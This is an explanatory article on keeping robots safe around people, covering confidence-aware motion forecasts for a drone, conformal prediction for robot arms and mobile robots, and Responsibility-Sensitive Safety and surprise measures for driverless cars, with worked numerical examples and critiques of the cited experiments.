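This example uses invented numbers. The person has only two actions, an expected one with *Q* = 0 and a deviation with *Q* = −1. The drone starts with a belief of 0.9 that β = 5 and 0.1 that β = 0.1. A deviation has a probability of 0.007 if β = 5 and 0.475 if β = 0.1.

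| What the person has done | Belief in β = 5 | Forecast chance that the next action is a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| One deviation | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Then three expected actions | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Then four more expected actions | 0.92 | 0.05 |

A single deviation removes most of the drone's confidence, and the person has to act as expected seven times in a row to restore it.

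The drone can also become too confident. If the person had started with twenty expected actions, she would have to deviate four times before the belief in β = 5 fell to 0.11. The drone therefore gives less weight to old evidence. In the model in the longer account, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022), β has a small chance at every time step of jumping to a new value drawn from the starting distribution.

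The drone forecasts the person's position by projecting her walk forward for each value of β and averaging the results, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. Nearly all the forecast probability lies along the direct route when β is high, and it spreads out in many directions when β is low. The method can also handle several possible destinations at once, and confidence then falls when her steps fit none of them.

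### From a forecast to a flight path

The drone's own motion is uncertain too. Its planner treats it as a point that can move at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, but a real drone has to tilt to accelerate, and draughts can push it off course. A method called FaSTrack calculates in advance how far the drone could stray from any planned path, assuming a limit on outside disturbances, and provides a controller that keeps it within that distance. For this drone, the limit is a box around each planned position.

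The box is a worst-case bound on the drone's position, and the forecast gives the probability of each position the person might occupy. The planner adds up the probabilities of all the positions where a drone somewhere in the box would collide with her. It treats any flight through a 30-centimetre square centred on her as a collision, whatever the drone's height. If the total probability at any point on a path exceeds 1 per cent, the planner rejects that point and looks for another route.

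The risk of the whole flight can still exceed 1 per cent. Suppose a path has three risky moments, with collision probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 per cent. The planner takes the highest, 0.9 per cent, as its estimate for the whole path, but the total could be as high as 2.4 per cent. Treating the moments as independent would usually be too pessimistic, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a fraction of a second later. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate tends to be optimistic, and rely on frequent replanning to compensate. Bajcsy describes the calculation as a heuristic approximation.

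The estimate also depends on the model of the person. Under that model, any finite β gives every possible step some probability, so a threshold of zero would make the drone avoid her entire reachable set. With a threshold of 1 per cent, even the low-confidence forecast covers only part of that set, as Bajcsy shows, and the share shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead. Low confidence therefore makes the drone more cautious without giving it a worst-case bound. Methods that calibrate forecasts against recorded errors can avoid assuming a human goal, but they rely on assumptions about the recordings.

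### Sixteen people and a coffee spill

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with motion-capture cameras that measured each person's position about 235 times a second. They then replayed the walks in simulation while a drone flew to its own destination. The people walked at about one metre per second, several times the drone's speed, so the drone couldn't rely on moving away at the last moment.

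The researchers compared the adaptive planner with two planners that kept the confidence parameter β fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05. They measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to arrive.

| The person's walk | Closest distance to the drone | The drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a known destination | Similar for all three planners | Similar for all three |
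| Around a spill missing from the model | Greatest with the adaptive planner | Shortest with the adaptive planner |
| To two known destinations, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three planners | Several seconds shorter with the adaptive planner |

Adapting the confidence did no harm when the model was right, and it improved both safety and speed near the spill, where the model was wrong. Bajcsy reports that the high-confidence planner kept forecasting a straight walk there and nearly caused a collision, while the low-confidence planner made sudden, excessive detours. The adaptive planner made a small correction to its course.

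The low-confidence planner let the drone get closer to people than the adaptive one did, which is surprising because a wide forecast should make the drone more cautious. This is possibly because a very wide forecast leaves little probability in any one place, though the researchers did not test this explanation. The drone's flying area was 3.66 metres square. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of her being in a particular 30-centimetre square would be about 0.7 per cent. If we ignore the box for tracking error, every point in the room would then pass the 1 per cent test. An uncertain forecast may therefore restrict the drone too little until the person is close.

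The recorded people couldn't react to the simulated drone, and the researchers measured distances, not injuries or near-misses. They also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### How much evidence the drone needs

The adaptive planner can't protect anyone from a person's first unexpected step, because until then her behaviour fits the model and the forecast stays narrow.

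Bajcsy used a map of a bookstore to calculate the shortest time in which a robot could establish that a person's behaviour did not fit its model. The time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Someone walking at one metre per second would cover 0.9 to 2.7 metres in that time. These times are best cases, in which each of the person's movements gives the robot as much information as possible.

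Gaining confidence can take longer. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* considers a robot that initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to a person walking straight ahead and 90 per cent to her moving at random. If she is walking straight, the robot takes at least 3.2 seconds to become 90 per cent confident of it. It takes up to 11.2 seconds if she keeps about 15 degrees off the expected line, a heading that is still plausible for someone walking straight but gives the robot little information.

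The paper proposes using the longest time as a waiting period. The robot guards against both kinds of behaviour until the period ends, then plans around the one it has identified. This avoids acting on a hasty guess, but a person crossing a small room may be gone before the 11 seconds have passed.

### When the person reacts

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the drone and that the drone alone is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The cafeteria planners, by contrast, relied on people to make room. If the person does step out of the way, the extra space usually helps. But she might dodge to the same side as the drone, and the forecast doesn't account for that.

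The walker's reaction can also reduce the drone's confidence in its forecast. If she swerves because the drone is approaching, the model counts the swerve as a departure from the shortest route without accounting for its cause. The drone then gives her more room.

The model's confidence also drops when people react to one another. Bajcsy describes a demonstration in which two drones shared a room with two people who had to walk round each other. The model treated each person separately, so its forecasts widened as the people met, and one drone waited until a person had passed. The forecasts narrowed again once the people had separated. In this case, the drop in confidence made up for the interaction missing from the model.

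Another approach is to model the reaction and check whether it occurs. Bajcsy also describes a robot car that estimates how much a nearby driver is responding to it. While the driver cooperates, the car can treat fewer situations as unsafe. When the driver stops matching the model, the car goes back to the full worst-case region. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a method that tracks the probability that the person is concerned about danger. The method allows for the person acting at random as well as doing what would be best for them.

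### Using the model only to rule steps out

The drone needs the model to give roughly correct probabilities. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) developed the earlier Hamilton-Jacobi method, which needs the model only to rule out steps below a probability threshold. This version maintains a belief about the person's destination and does not estimate β.

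The method has to update that belief along each imagined path. Someone who has just stepped towards the door is more likely to step that way again. If the planner used only its starting belief, it would in effect treat her as choosing a new destination at random after each step.

Bajcsy's thesis reports a test on a small wheeled robot whose model included two possible destinations for a person. The person walked to a third, halfway between them. Using an ordinary probabilistic forecast, the robot kept predicting that she would turn towards one of the known destinations, and it collided with her. When it avoided her full reachable set, it had to leave the test area to get round her. With the new method, it changed course early and reached its goal without a collision.

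In simulations where the person's steps varied in efficiency, the forecast region was about twice as large as the ordinary probabilistic one but only about 45 per cent of the size of the full reachable set. The forecast remained relatively accurate when the person had an unknown destination or walked round an unknown obstacle. These simulations used only seven destinations and seven obstacles, so they cover only some of the ways people can depart from a model.

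The method's guarantee holds only if every step the person is reasonably likely to take passes the model's probability threshold, though the probabilities themselves need not be right. If a sudden turn back towards the robot falls below the threshold, the forecast may not cover it. Lowering the threshold protects against more of these turns but brings the forecast region closer to the full reachable set. Adding many possible destinations to the model isn't a practical remedy, because the computation grows exponentially with their number.

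### Faster forecasts for more people

The early demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people, partly because the forecasts took too long to compute. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the forecasts by following 8,192 randomly sampled walks instead of calculating a probability for every position. Each sample has its own destination and value of β, drawn from the robot's current beliefs. A graphics processor moves all the samples forward in parallel.

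On a graphics processor, a ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds, or about 125 forecasts a second. The same sampling method took 2.493 seconds in plain Python on an ordinary processor, about 300 times as long. Compiling the code cut the ordinary processor's time to 0.229 seconds, which was still about 29 times as long as on the graphics processor. The researchers did not time the drone's original software.

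They also tested a wheeled robot in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres, where up to five people walked between destinations. The system produced 11 forecasts a second for five people. With two people and a different planner, it produced 45 a second, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

Lu and colleagues saw near-misses even with faster forecasts, and attribute them to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also saw people often adjust their movements in response to the robot. The paper gives no collision or near-miss rates, so it doesn't establish whether the faster system was safer.

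The safety test was also looser than the drone's. The planner added a heavy penalty where the collision probability reached 10 per cent, while the drone rejected every point above 1 per cent. The planner also had no worst-case box for tracking error, though the researchers suggest adding one.

With several people in the room, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, a milder form of the freezing seen in crowds. The researchers nearly eliminated fast movements from the forecast for anyone standing still by setting *Q* to minus infinity for those movements. Such a movement has zero probability at any positive β, so it stays excluded even when the robot loses confidence in its forecast. Someone who suddenly hurries off is outside the forecast until the camera detects that she is moving. The change lets the robot move more freely, but it removes the adaptive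 protection in a situation where a person may move unexpectedly.

### A wide berth for some people and not others

The drone can fly efficiently near people whose movements fit its model but has to be more careful near everyone else. It may pass fairly close to someone walking straight to a known door, but swing wide or wait when someone is looking for lost keys or pacing during a phone call, although neither is strange behavior.

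The drone can also treat the same person differently from one moment to the next. In the worked example, a single deviation affected the forecast for several actions afterwards. A visitor who entered the room during that time would see the drone keeping well away from someone who was walking normally.

An engineer measuring the drone's repeatability couldn't recreate a trial just by putting the drone and the person back in the same positions, because the drone's belief depends on how the person walked there. The engineer would also have to reproduce the walk or reset the belief before each trial.

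These changes can be more abrupt when the software limits confidence to a few discrete values. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) warns that switching from one value to another can then greatly alter the region the robot avoids. Smoother changes would probably be easier to follow, but none of these experiments tested whether people could anticipate the robot.

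How much efficiency the drone loses depends on who uses the building. In an office where most people walk directly between desks and doors, it would seldom have to slow down or detour. On a children's ward, a model that assumes people take the shortest route would be wrong so often that the drone might spend most of its time waiting or taking detours.

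## A robot arm with statistically calibrated forecasts of human movement

The drone got its probabilities from a model of how people walk, so a mistake in the model also made the probabilities wrong. *Conformal prediction* does not need such a model and works with any forecasting program. It measures how far the program's past forecasts were from people's recorded movements, then draws a region around each new forecast large enough to cover errors of that size. But it assumes that the people the robot will meet resemble the people in the recordings.

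### From past errors to a radius

Suppose an engineer has a program that forecasts where a worker's hand will be in 0.4 seconds. She tests it on 99 recordings that she did not use to train it and measures how far each forecast is from the hand's real position. She accepts a miss rate of 5 per cent, so she sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th. If that error is 12 centimetres (an invented figure), a sphere of that radius around the next forecast will contain the hand with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

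If the next movement comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together. The radius covers the lowest 95 places, so the error has a 95% chance of falling within it. This holds even if the program forecasts poorly, but the sphere is then larger.

Statisticians call this *split* conformal prediction, because the engineer splits her recordings into one set for training and another for calibration. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With *k* recorded errors and an accepted miss rate δ, the radius is the *p*th smallest error, where

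*p* = (*k* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If *p* is larger than *k*, there are too few recordings and the radius is infinite. The guaranteed probability is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected. With only 99 recordings, the true coverage of the radius she computes could easily be 92 or 97 per cent.

A robot has to avoid people along its whole path, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the miss rate equally among the time steps. A 5 per cent rate over 20 steps leaves 0.25 per cent for each, which raises the minimum number of recordings from 19 to 399. Their planner then adds the radius to the required clearance. If the robot must stay half a metre from people and the radius is 0.3 metres, the planner keeps it at least 0.8 metres from the forecast position. If the planner can find such a path, the robot keeps its clearance for the whole trip with the chosen probability.

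Very low miss rates are hard to achieve with this method. A rate of one in a million requires 999,999 recordings, and the radius is then the largest error among them, so a single outlier can determine it.

### Spheres around thirteen joints

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, added conformal forecasts to the safety shield that Thumm and Althoff described in 2022. The arm still begins a piece of movement only if it can follow it with a complete stop before reaching the person. But the shield no longer has to assume that every part of the body could move at 2 metres per second in any direction. It works from camera images instead:

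1. A neural network finds 13 of the person's joints in the images from two cameras. The system combines the two views into positions in space and estimates how uncertain each position is.
2. From the last 50 images, or two seconds of movement, another network forecasts where each joint will be at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds. It also estimates the uncertainty of each forecast.
3. Conformal calibration turns each forecast into a sphere that should contain the joint 99.99 per cent of the time.
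4. The shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules, adds the thickness of the limb, and checks whether the arm could enter any of them before it stops.

The spheres change size with the network's estimated uncertainty. The system divides each recorded error by the uncertainty the network estimated for that forecast, then ranks the results to get a multiplier for each joint and moment. Suppose the multiplier for a wrist is 6. When both cameras see the wrist clearly and the estimated uncertainty is 1 centimetre, the sphere has a radius of 6 centimetres. If a box partly hides the wrist and the uncertainty triples, the radius grows to 18 centimetres. The arm may then stop even though the worker's hand hasn't moved, and the worker can't see why.

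The calibration may not hold for images unlike those in the recordings, so a monitor scores every image and rejects unfamiliar ones. A forecast needs 50 images in a row. If the monitor rejected 5 per cent of images and the system simply discarded them, 92 per cent of forecasts would fail. Instead, the system fills each gap with its own earlier forecast and accepts new forecasts again after three good images. Compared with waiting for 50, this reduced interruptions by 24 per cent and raised the average forecast error by about 2 per cent. However, Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration does not cover the reused forecasts.

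### One dangerous failure in a million hours

Machine-safety standards rate a protective system by how often it fails dangerously. Robots that work near people commonly need *performance level d*, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour, so if every missed forecast counted as a dangerous failure, it could miss at most about one forecast in a trillion checks. Directly calibrating for that rate would take more than a thousand years of video at 25 images a second.

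Thumm and colleagues get round this by pointing out that a wrong forecast is usually harmless. The person has to be near the arm, and the two have to touch during a movement that the shield had approved. The hourly failure rate is therefore at most

checks per hour × P(forecast fails) × P(dangerous contact, if the forecast fails)

They estimated the chance of a failed forecast from recordings in Human3.6M, a standard collection of human movement. Each forecast consists of 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at ten moments, and fails if any sphere misses its joint. Forecasts therefore fail far more often than single spheres miss. They put the forecast failure rate at no more than 1.3 per cent.

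For the chance of contact, they took the failed forecasts and replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm that was picking up and placing objects. The arm touched the person in a dangerous way four times. To reach 99.999 per cent confidence in the final figure, they used an upper limit on the contact rate, which works out at about 8 in 100 billion, rather than the observed 1.5. The result just meets the target:

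900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

The 265 billion placements, though, reuse about 430 failed forecasts from one person rather than adding new human movement. The researchers trained the system on five people, calibrated it on half the recordings of a sixth and tested it on a seventh. For the seventh person, the spheres missed 1.6 times in 10,000 instead of the intended once. The excess is small, but it could be larger for someone else, and one test subject is too few to estimate by how much.

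They also removed every movement faster than 2 metres per second from the test data, because the worst-case method they compared against assumes no one moves faster. The failure estimate therefore doesn't cover faster movements, such as a quick lunge for a falling part.

The estimate also depends on how close people come to the arm. In the simulation, the person was always within 10 metres and was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. If contacts rose in proportion to time in the path, another eight seconds an hour would push the upper limit over the target. Simulating more placements might bring the limit back down, since the four observed contacts suggest a true rate several times lower.

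To be certified, a system must meet the target and also have the other measures the standard requires, such as fault detection and protection against software errors. Thumm and colleagues note that their system has no backup hardware.

### How much space the forecasts save

The researchers compared four ways of drawing the regions.

| Basis for the regions | Median volume | Dangerous contacts in simulation | Upper limit on failures per million hours |
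|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed of 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 0.16 |
| A calibrated multiplier for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 0.95 |
| One calibrated multiplier for everything | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 0.02 |
| The network's own uncertainty, without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 16,100 |

The main version's median region is 7.6 times smaller by volume than the worst-case one. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the radius shrinks only by about half, from about 55 centimetres to 28. That could still matter at a workbench, where a person and an arm may be reaching for the same tray. But the upper limit on dangerous failures is also about six times higher.

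The uncalibrated version uses the network's uncertainty estimates without correcting them and assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Its regions are tiny, and its upper limit on dangerous failures is equivalent to one every 62 hours.

With one multiplier for everything, the spheres should all be correct at once for 99.99 per cent of forecasts. This version had a lower failure limit and a smaller median region than the worst-case method. But its regions became very large when the network was very uncertain. The largest 5 per cent exceeded 6.3 cubic metres, about twice the corresponding figure for the worst-case method.

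The researchers also ran the system on a real arm with a single depth camera, and the arm stopped before the operator could reach it in every trial. They don't give the number of trials or say how much more work the arm could do. Processing took a median of 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres. The researchers list guaranteed timing as future work.

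### The pedestrian who steps back

The counting argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the recorded errors and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent recordings of the same population under the same conditions satisfy this requirement. Exchangeability may fail if a factory calibrates with its day shift and then hires a less experienced night shift.

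A test can also be designed to satisfy exchangeability. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) evaluated *SPARC*, a method for forecasting body movement, by shuffling short stretches of recorded movement, calibrating on 512 of them and testing on the next 1,024. This tests the calibration fairly, but the same people can appear in both sets, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for people it was not calibrated on.

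A robot can break exchangeability even if the people around it stay the same, because they react to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers record 99 pedestrians walking past a robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second. None of them react to the robot at that speed, and the 95th smallest forecast error is 0.2 metres. Using that error as the radius of the region around each forecast leaves enough room for the robot to move at 1.5 metres per second. At the higher speed, three in ten pedestrians step back by 0.6 metres, perhaps into the gap where the robot was going to pass behind them. The region then covers about 66 per cent of pedestrians instead of 95 per cent.

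Recording everyone again at the new speed increases the radius to allow for the people who step back, so the planner slows the robot down. At the lower speed nobody steps back, so the next recordings give a small radius and the robot speeds up again.

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not change how people behave. They argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians. The assumption becomes less accurate if engineers use the smaller regions for their main purpose, which is to let the robot drive faster or closer to people.

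### Calibrating while the robot moves

The robot could instead recalibrate continually from what it sees. In *adaptive* conformal prediction, it compares each forecast with what the person then did and changes the miss rate used to choose the radius:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly the rate changes. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.02, one miss cuts the rate from 5 to 3.1 per cent, which enlarges the region. The next 19 successful forecasts return the rate to 5 per cent.

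*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) proves, without assuming exchangeability, that the average coverage of forecasts one step ahead approaches the target over time. With the settings above, average coverage would be at least 94.6 per cent over 1,000 steps. But the robot could achieve that average by forecasting well in quiet stretches and missing whenever somebody changed direction. Like the drone that tracked its confidence, the robot gives people more room only after a forecast has been wrong.

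Dixit and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who stops because a robot comes too close. They tested the method on a drone that had to avoid a flying frisbee, which can change course but can't react to the drone.

### Allowing for reactions in advance

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) enlarge the region before the robot changes its behaviour. They assume a limit on how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the robot's plan. In an invented example, the recorded radius is 0.2 metres and people shift by at most 0.4 metres for each extra metre per second of robot speed. Speeding up by 0.25 metres per second then requires a radius of 0.3 metres. Engineers collect new data with the robot running the new plan, and the radius may shrink again. The chosen safety probability holds at every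 stage, with a stated confidence that accounts for the limited data.

The method was tested in simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the forecasts ignored. The target was for the forecast region to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90 per cent of runs. With the method, the region's radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed on target. With a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every change without the method's extra allowance also gave almost no coverage at first, but coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing. A pedestrian who leaves the region is not necessarily hit, particularly when backing away from the car.

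In their other simulation, a drone flew among five others and never collided with them under any of the methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little when the first drone changed its plan.

The method needs a safe starting radius and a valid limit on people's reactions. Sudden reactions make that limit hard to set. If a pedestrian ignores a robot moving at 1 metre per second but jumps back 0.6 metres from one moving at 1.01, the limit would have to be 60 metres for each extra metre per second, and the robot could hardly change speed. The paper gives a way to estimate the limit from data, but its proof requires the true limit. The car also needed 1,000 runs at every stage, which is easy in simulation. A hospital would have to arrange 1,000 encounters with one cautious version of a robot before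 it could try a slightly faster one.

Simulated people could replace some of those encounters. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) alternate between planning the robot's motion and calibrating on simulated people who respond to that plan, in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. How well the calibration holds for real people depends on how realistic the simulated reactions are.

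### Controlling the size of the error

Conformal prediction treats a miss of one centimetre the same as a miss of one metre. *Conformal risk control* limits the average of a loss that the designer chooses, so large errors count for more. Gonzales and colleagues use it to set the margin in a *safety filter*, which changes an ordinary controller's commands as little as possible to keep the robot safe.

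The filter uses a safety value *h*, the squared distance in metres between the robot and the person, minus one, so *h* reaches zero when they are a metre apart. In simplified form, the filter lets *h* fall by no more than its current value per second. The gap may therefore close at up to 0.75 metres per second when they are two metres apart (*h* = 3), but at only 0.18 metres per second when they are 1.2 metres apart (*h* = 0.44).

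How fast the gap closes depends partly on the person, so the filter uses a forecast and adds a margin λ for forecast errors. The loss is how far an error exceeds λ. If five errors in 100 exceed the margin by 0.1 each, the average loss is 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01. If one of the five exceeds it by 2 instead, the average rises to 0.024 and λ has to increase, although the same number of errors exceed the margin. The full method also gives recent data more weight and corrects for the limited number of samples.

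Gonzales and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation. In 100 head-on meetings, a simulated person passed randomly on the left or right. In another 500 runs, the robot crossed crowds generated by a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Filter | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for forecast errors | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
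| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that changes with the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The fixed margin prevented every head-on collision, but the robot seldom reached its goal in the eight seconds allowed. The changing margin was nearly as safe in the head-on tests, and in the crowd tests it did better on both safety and reaching the goal. The robot still broke its safety limit in about half of the crowd tests, usually without a collision.

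These results are encouraging, but the guarantee behind them is weaker than it looks because a small neural network sets the changing margin by imitating margins calculated beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that this network makes errors and that the robot fell slightly short of the intended 99 per cent safety.

The proof also requires an addition to λ that the published algorithm omits. For 99 per cent safety with an average loss of 0.01, the addition is at least 1, which equals the safety value of a robot 1.4 metres from a person. It must be larger still if the data are not exchangeable, by an amount the researchers say is difficult to compute.

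The tests also don't show how people would react to the robot. The crowd model is based on recordings that contain no robots, so the simulated people respond to one as if it were another pedestrian. Gonzales and colleagues expect both versions of their filter to perform worse if behaviour in real use differs from the training data.

### Good coverage on average, poor coverage for some

Even if exchangeability holds, the guaranteed probability is an average over everyone the robot meets, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of these people are walking adults, 3 per cent are children and 2 per cent use wheelchairs. If the robot's predicted regions contain the adults 97 per cent of the time, the children 60 per cent and the wheelchair users 55 per cent, overall coverage is still 95 per cent and the guarantee is met.

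According to Hossain and colleagues, providing strong guarantees for particular cases without further assumptions is an open problem. They found that in the tenth of cases where their network was least certain, the average error was 1.79 times the overall average. Enlarging the region when the network is uncertain should help, but its estimated uncertainty may be low even when its forecasts are wrong for people who rarely appear in its training data.

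A more direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Hossain and colleagues do this for different levels of uncertainty, and the same method works for children or wheelchair users, but it takes a lot of data. With 30 recordings of children and a 5 per cent miss rate, the radius equals the largest error among them. At the 99.99 per cent level that Thumm and colleagues use for each joint, every group would need at least 9,999 forecasts. Those would have to come from many people, since thousands of forecasts from two wheelchair users would mostly reflect how those two move. For wheelchair users, the capsules would also need a new shape, because they follow the body's joints and leave out the frame of the chair.

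The robot would then have to recognise which group a person belongs to. If it mistook a child for a small adult, it would use the wrong radius. A hospital could avoid this by using the largest group's radius for everybody, but the arm would stop earlier than it needs to for most people.

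## Driverless taxis in city traffic

A driverless taxi encounters whoever is on the road, including children, drunk drivers and tourists who have never seen one. Its engineers cannot record all these people in advance, as engineers calibrating a robot arm can record the people who will work beside it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports on its safety page that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

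Driverless taxis could not operate in city traffic under a worst-case bound like the one that protects factory workers, because on an ordinary two-way street oncoming cars pass a metre or two away and any of them could swerve across. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car boxed in on a busy road, which cannot guarantee that the cars around it won't hit it. They therefore ask that a self-driving car never cause an accident, rather than that it never be in one.

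### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a model from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas. Human drivers already assume that others will behave reasonably, and RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers.

The model has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, it must take care where it can't see, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. The rule about the car in front requires a gap of at least

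*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*_own − *v*_f² / 2*b*_front

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* while it responds and will then brake at *b*_own or harder, and that the front car will brake no harder than *b*_front.

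As an invented example, suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second. The robot takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8. The robot covers 7.75 metres while responding and 32 metres while braking, and the front car covers about 14.1 metres before it stops, so the robot needs a gap of about 25.7 metres.

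If the gap becomes too small, the robot must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof works by induction, like the one for the factory arm's shield. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions for cars in a single lane if its assumptions hold.

The robot can apply the rule to each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest limit. This takes far less computation than the cafeteria robot's joint forecasts, but the result depends heavily on the chosen values.

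| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Robot takes 1 second to respond | 38.1 m |
| Robot can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 39.8 m |

If every car were 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,790 cars an hour at the original gap, but only about 1,220 if they all allowed for the car in front stopping instantly.

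### Who chooses the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. The values could differ between robots and people, and between dry and icy roads.

The engineering body IEEE has since published a standard, 2846-2022, that sets out which kinds of assumption a developer has to consider, at a minimum, about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a number of traffic scenarios. IEEE's working group lists an amendment, 2846a-2025, as awaiting publication. A companion document, 3321-2024, describes ways to choose values for the assumptions and to check that choice, according to IEEE (2024). Developers therefore still seem to have much freedom in choosing the values, and they have a commercial interest in cars that don't drive needlessly slowly.

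The standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction, such as a missed cyclist, and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Other drivers can also break the formula's assumptions. Suppose the front car in the example hits a parked lorry and stops dead. Under the formula's assumptions about the robot, it needs 39.8 metres to stop but has only 25.7, so it would hit the wreck at about 10.6 metres per second. But if the robot held its speed while responding and then braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop with about 4 metres to spare. Cautious assumptions about how the robot responds and brakes can therefore make up for some of the optimistic assumptions about the car in front.

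### Measuring surprise in traffic

RSS limits what a car may do, but it doesn't measure whether other drivers anticipate the car's behaviour. Waymo researchers have developed measures that could. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) uses a neural network trained on real traffic to forecast where a vehicle will be, then scores how far its actual movement departs from the forecast. The forecast stands in for the expectations of a nearby driver.

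The usual measure of surprise is *surprisal*, −log P(*x*), where P(*x*) is the forecast probability of what happened. This gives a positive score even when the likeliest thing happens, and for a continuous quantity such as position it depends on how finely the forecast divides up the road. The researchers' alternative, *Residual Information*, avoids both problems by comparing the outcome with the likeliest one:

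*R* = log(P(likeliest outcome) / P(*x*))

The table gives both scores for an invented forecast, using natural logarithms.

| What the car does | Forecast probability | Surprisal | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Brakes gently | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Swerves | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.48 |

A car that has just slammed on its brakes is still almost where everyone expected it to be, so a measure based on current position reacts late. The researchers' other measure, *Antithesis*, compares an old and a new forecast of the same future moment:

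*A* = Σ P_new(*x*) log(P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*))

The sum includes only outcomes that have become more likely and were unlikely under the old forecast, meaning that their log probability was below the forecast's average. For continuous positions, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose a car on a motorway has its indicator on. The old forecast gives a 48 per cent chance that it will change lanes, 48 per cent that it will stay in lane and 4 per cent that it will brake hard. If the new forecast gives the lane change 98 per cent and the other two outcomes 1 per cent each, Antithesis is zero, because a lane change was already likely. *Bayesian surprise*, the standard measure of changed beliefs, would be about 0.65. If the new forecast instead gives hard braking a 90 per cent chance, Antithesis is 2.8.

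Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on only two events recorded by Waymo cars: a car cutting in front of a neighbouring car, and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. The scores were meant to peak at about the moment of each manoeuvre, and the new measures produced cleaner signals than the old ones. This was a proof of concept, and nobody asked the drivers or any onlookers how surprised they were. The researchers also had not yet worked out how to ignore surprises that don't matter, such as a pedestrian crossing a path in a nearby park.

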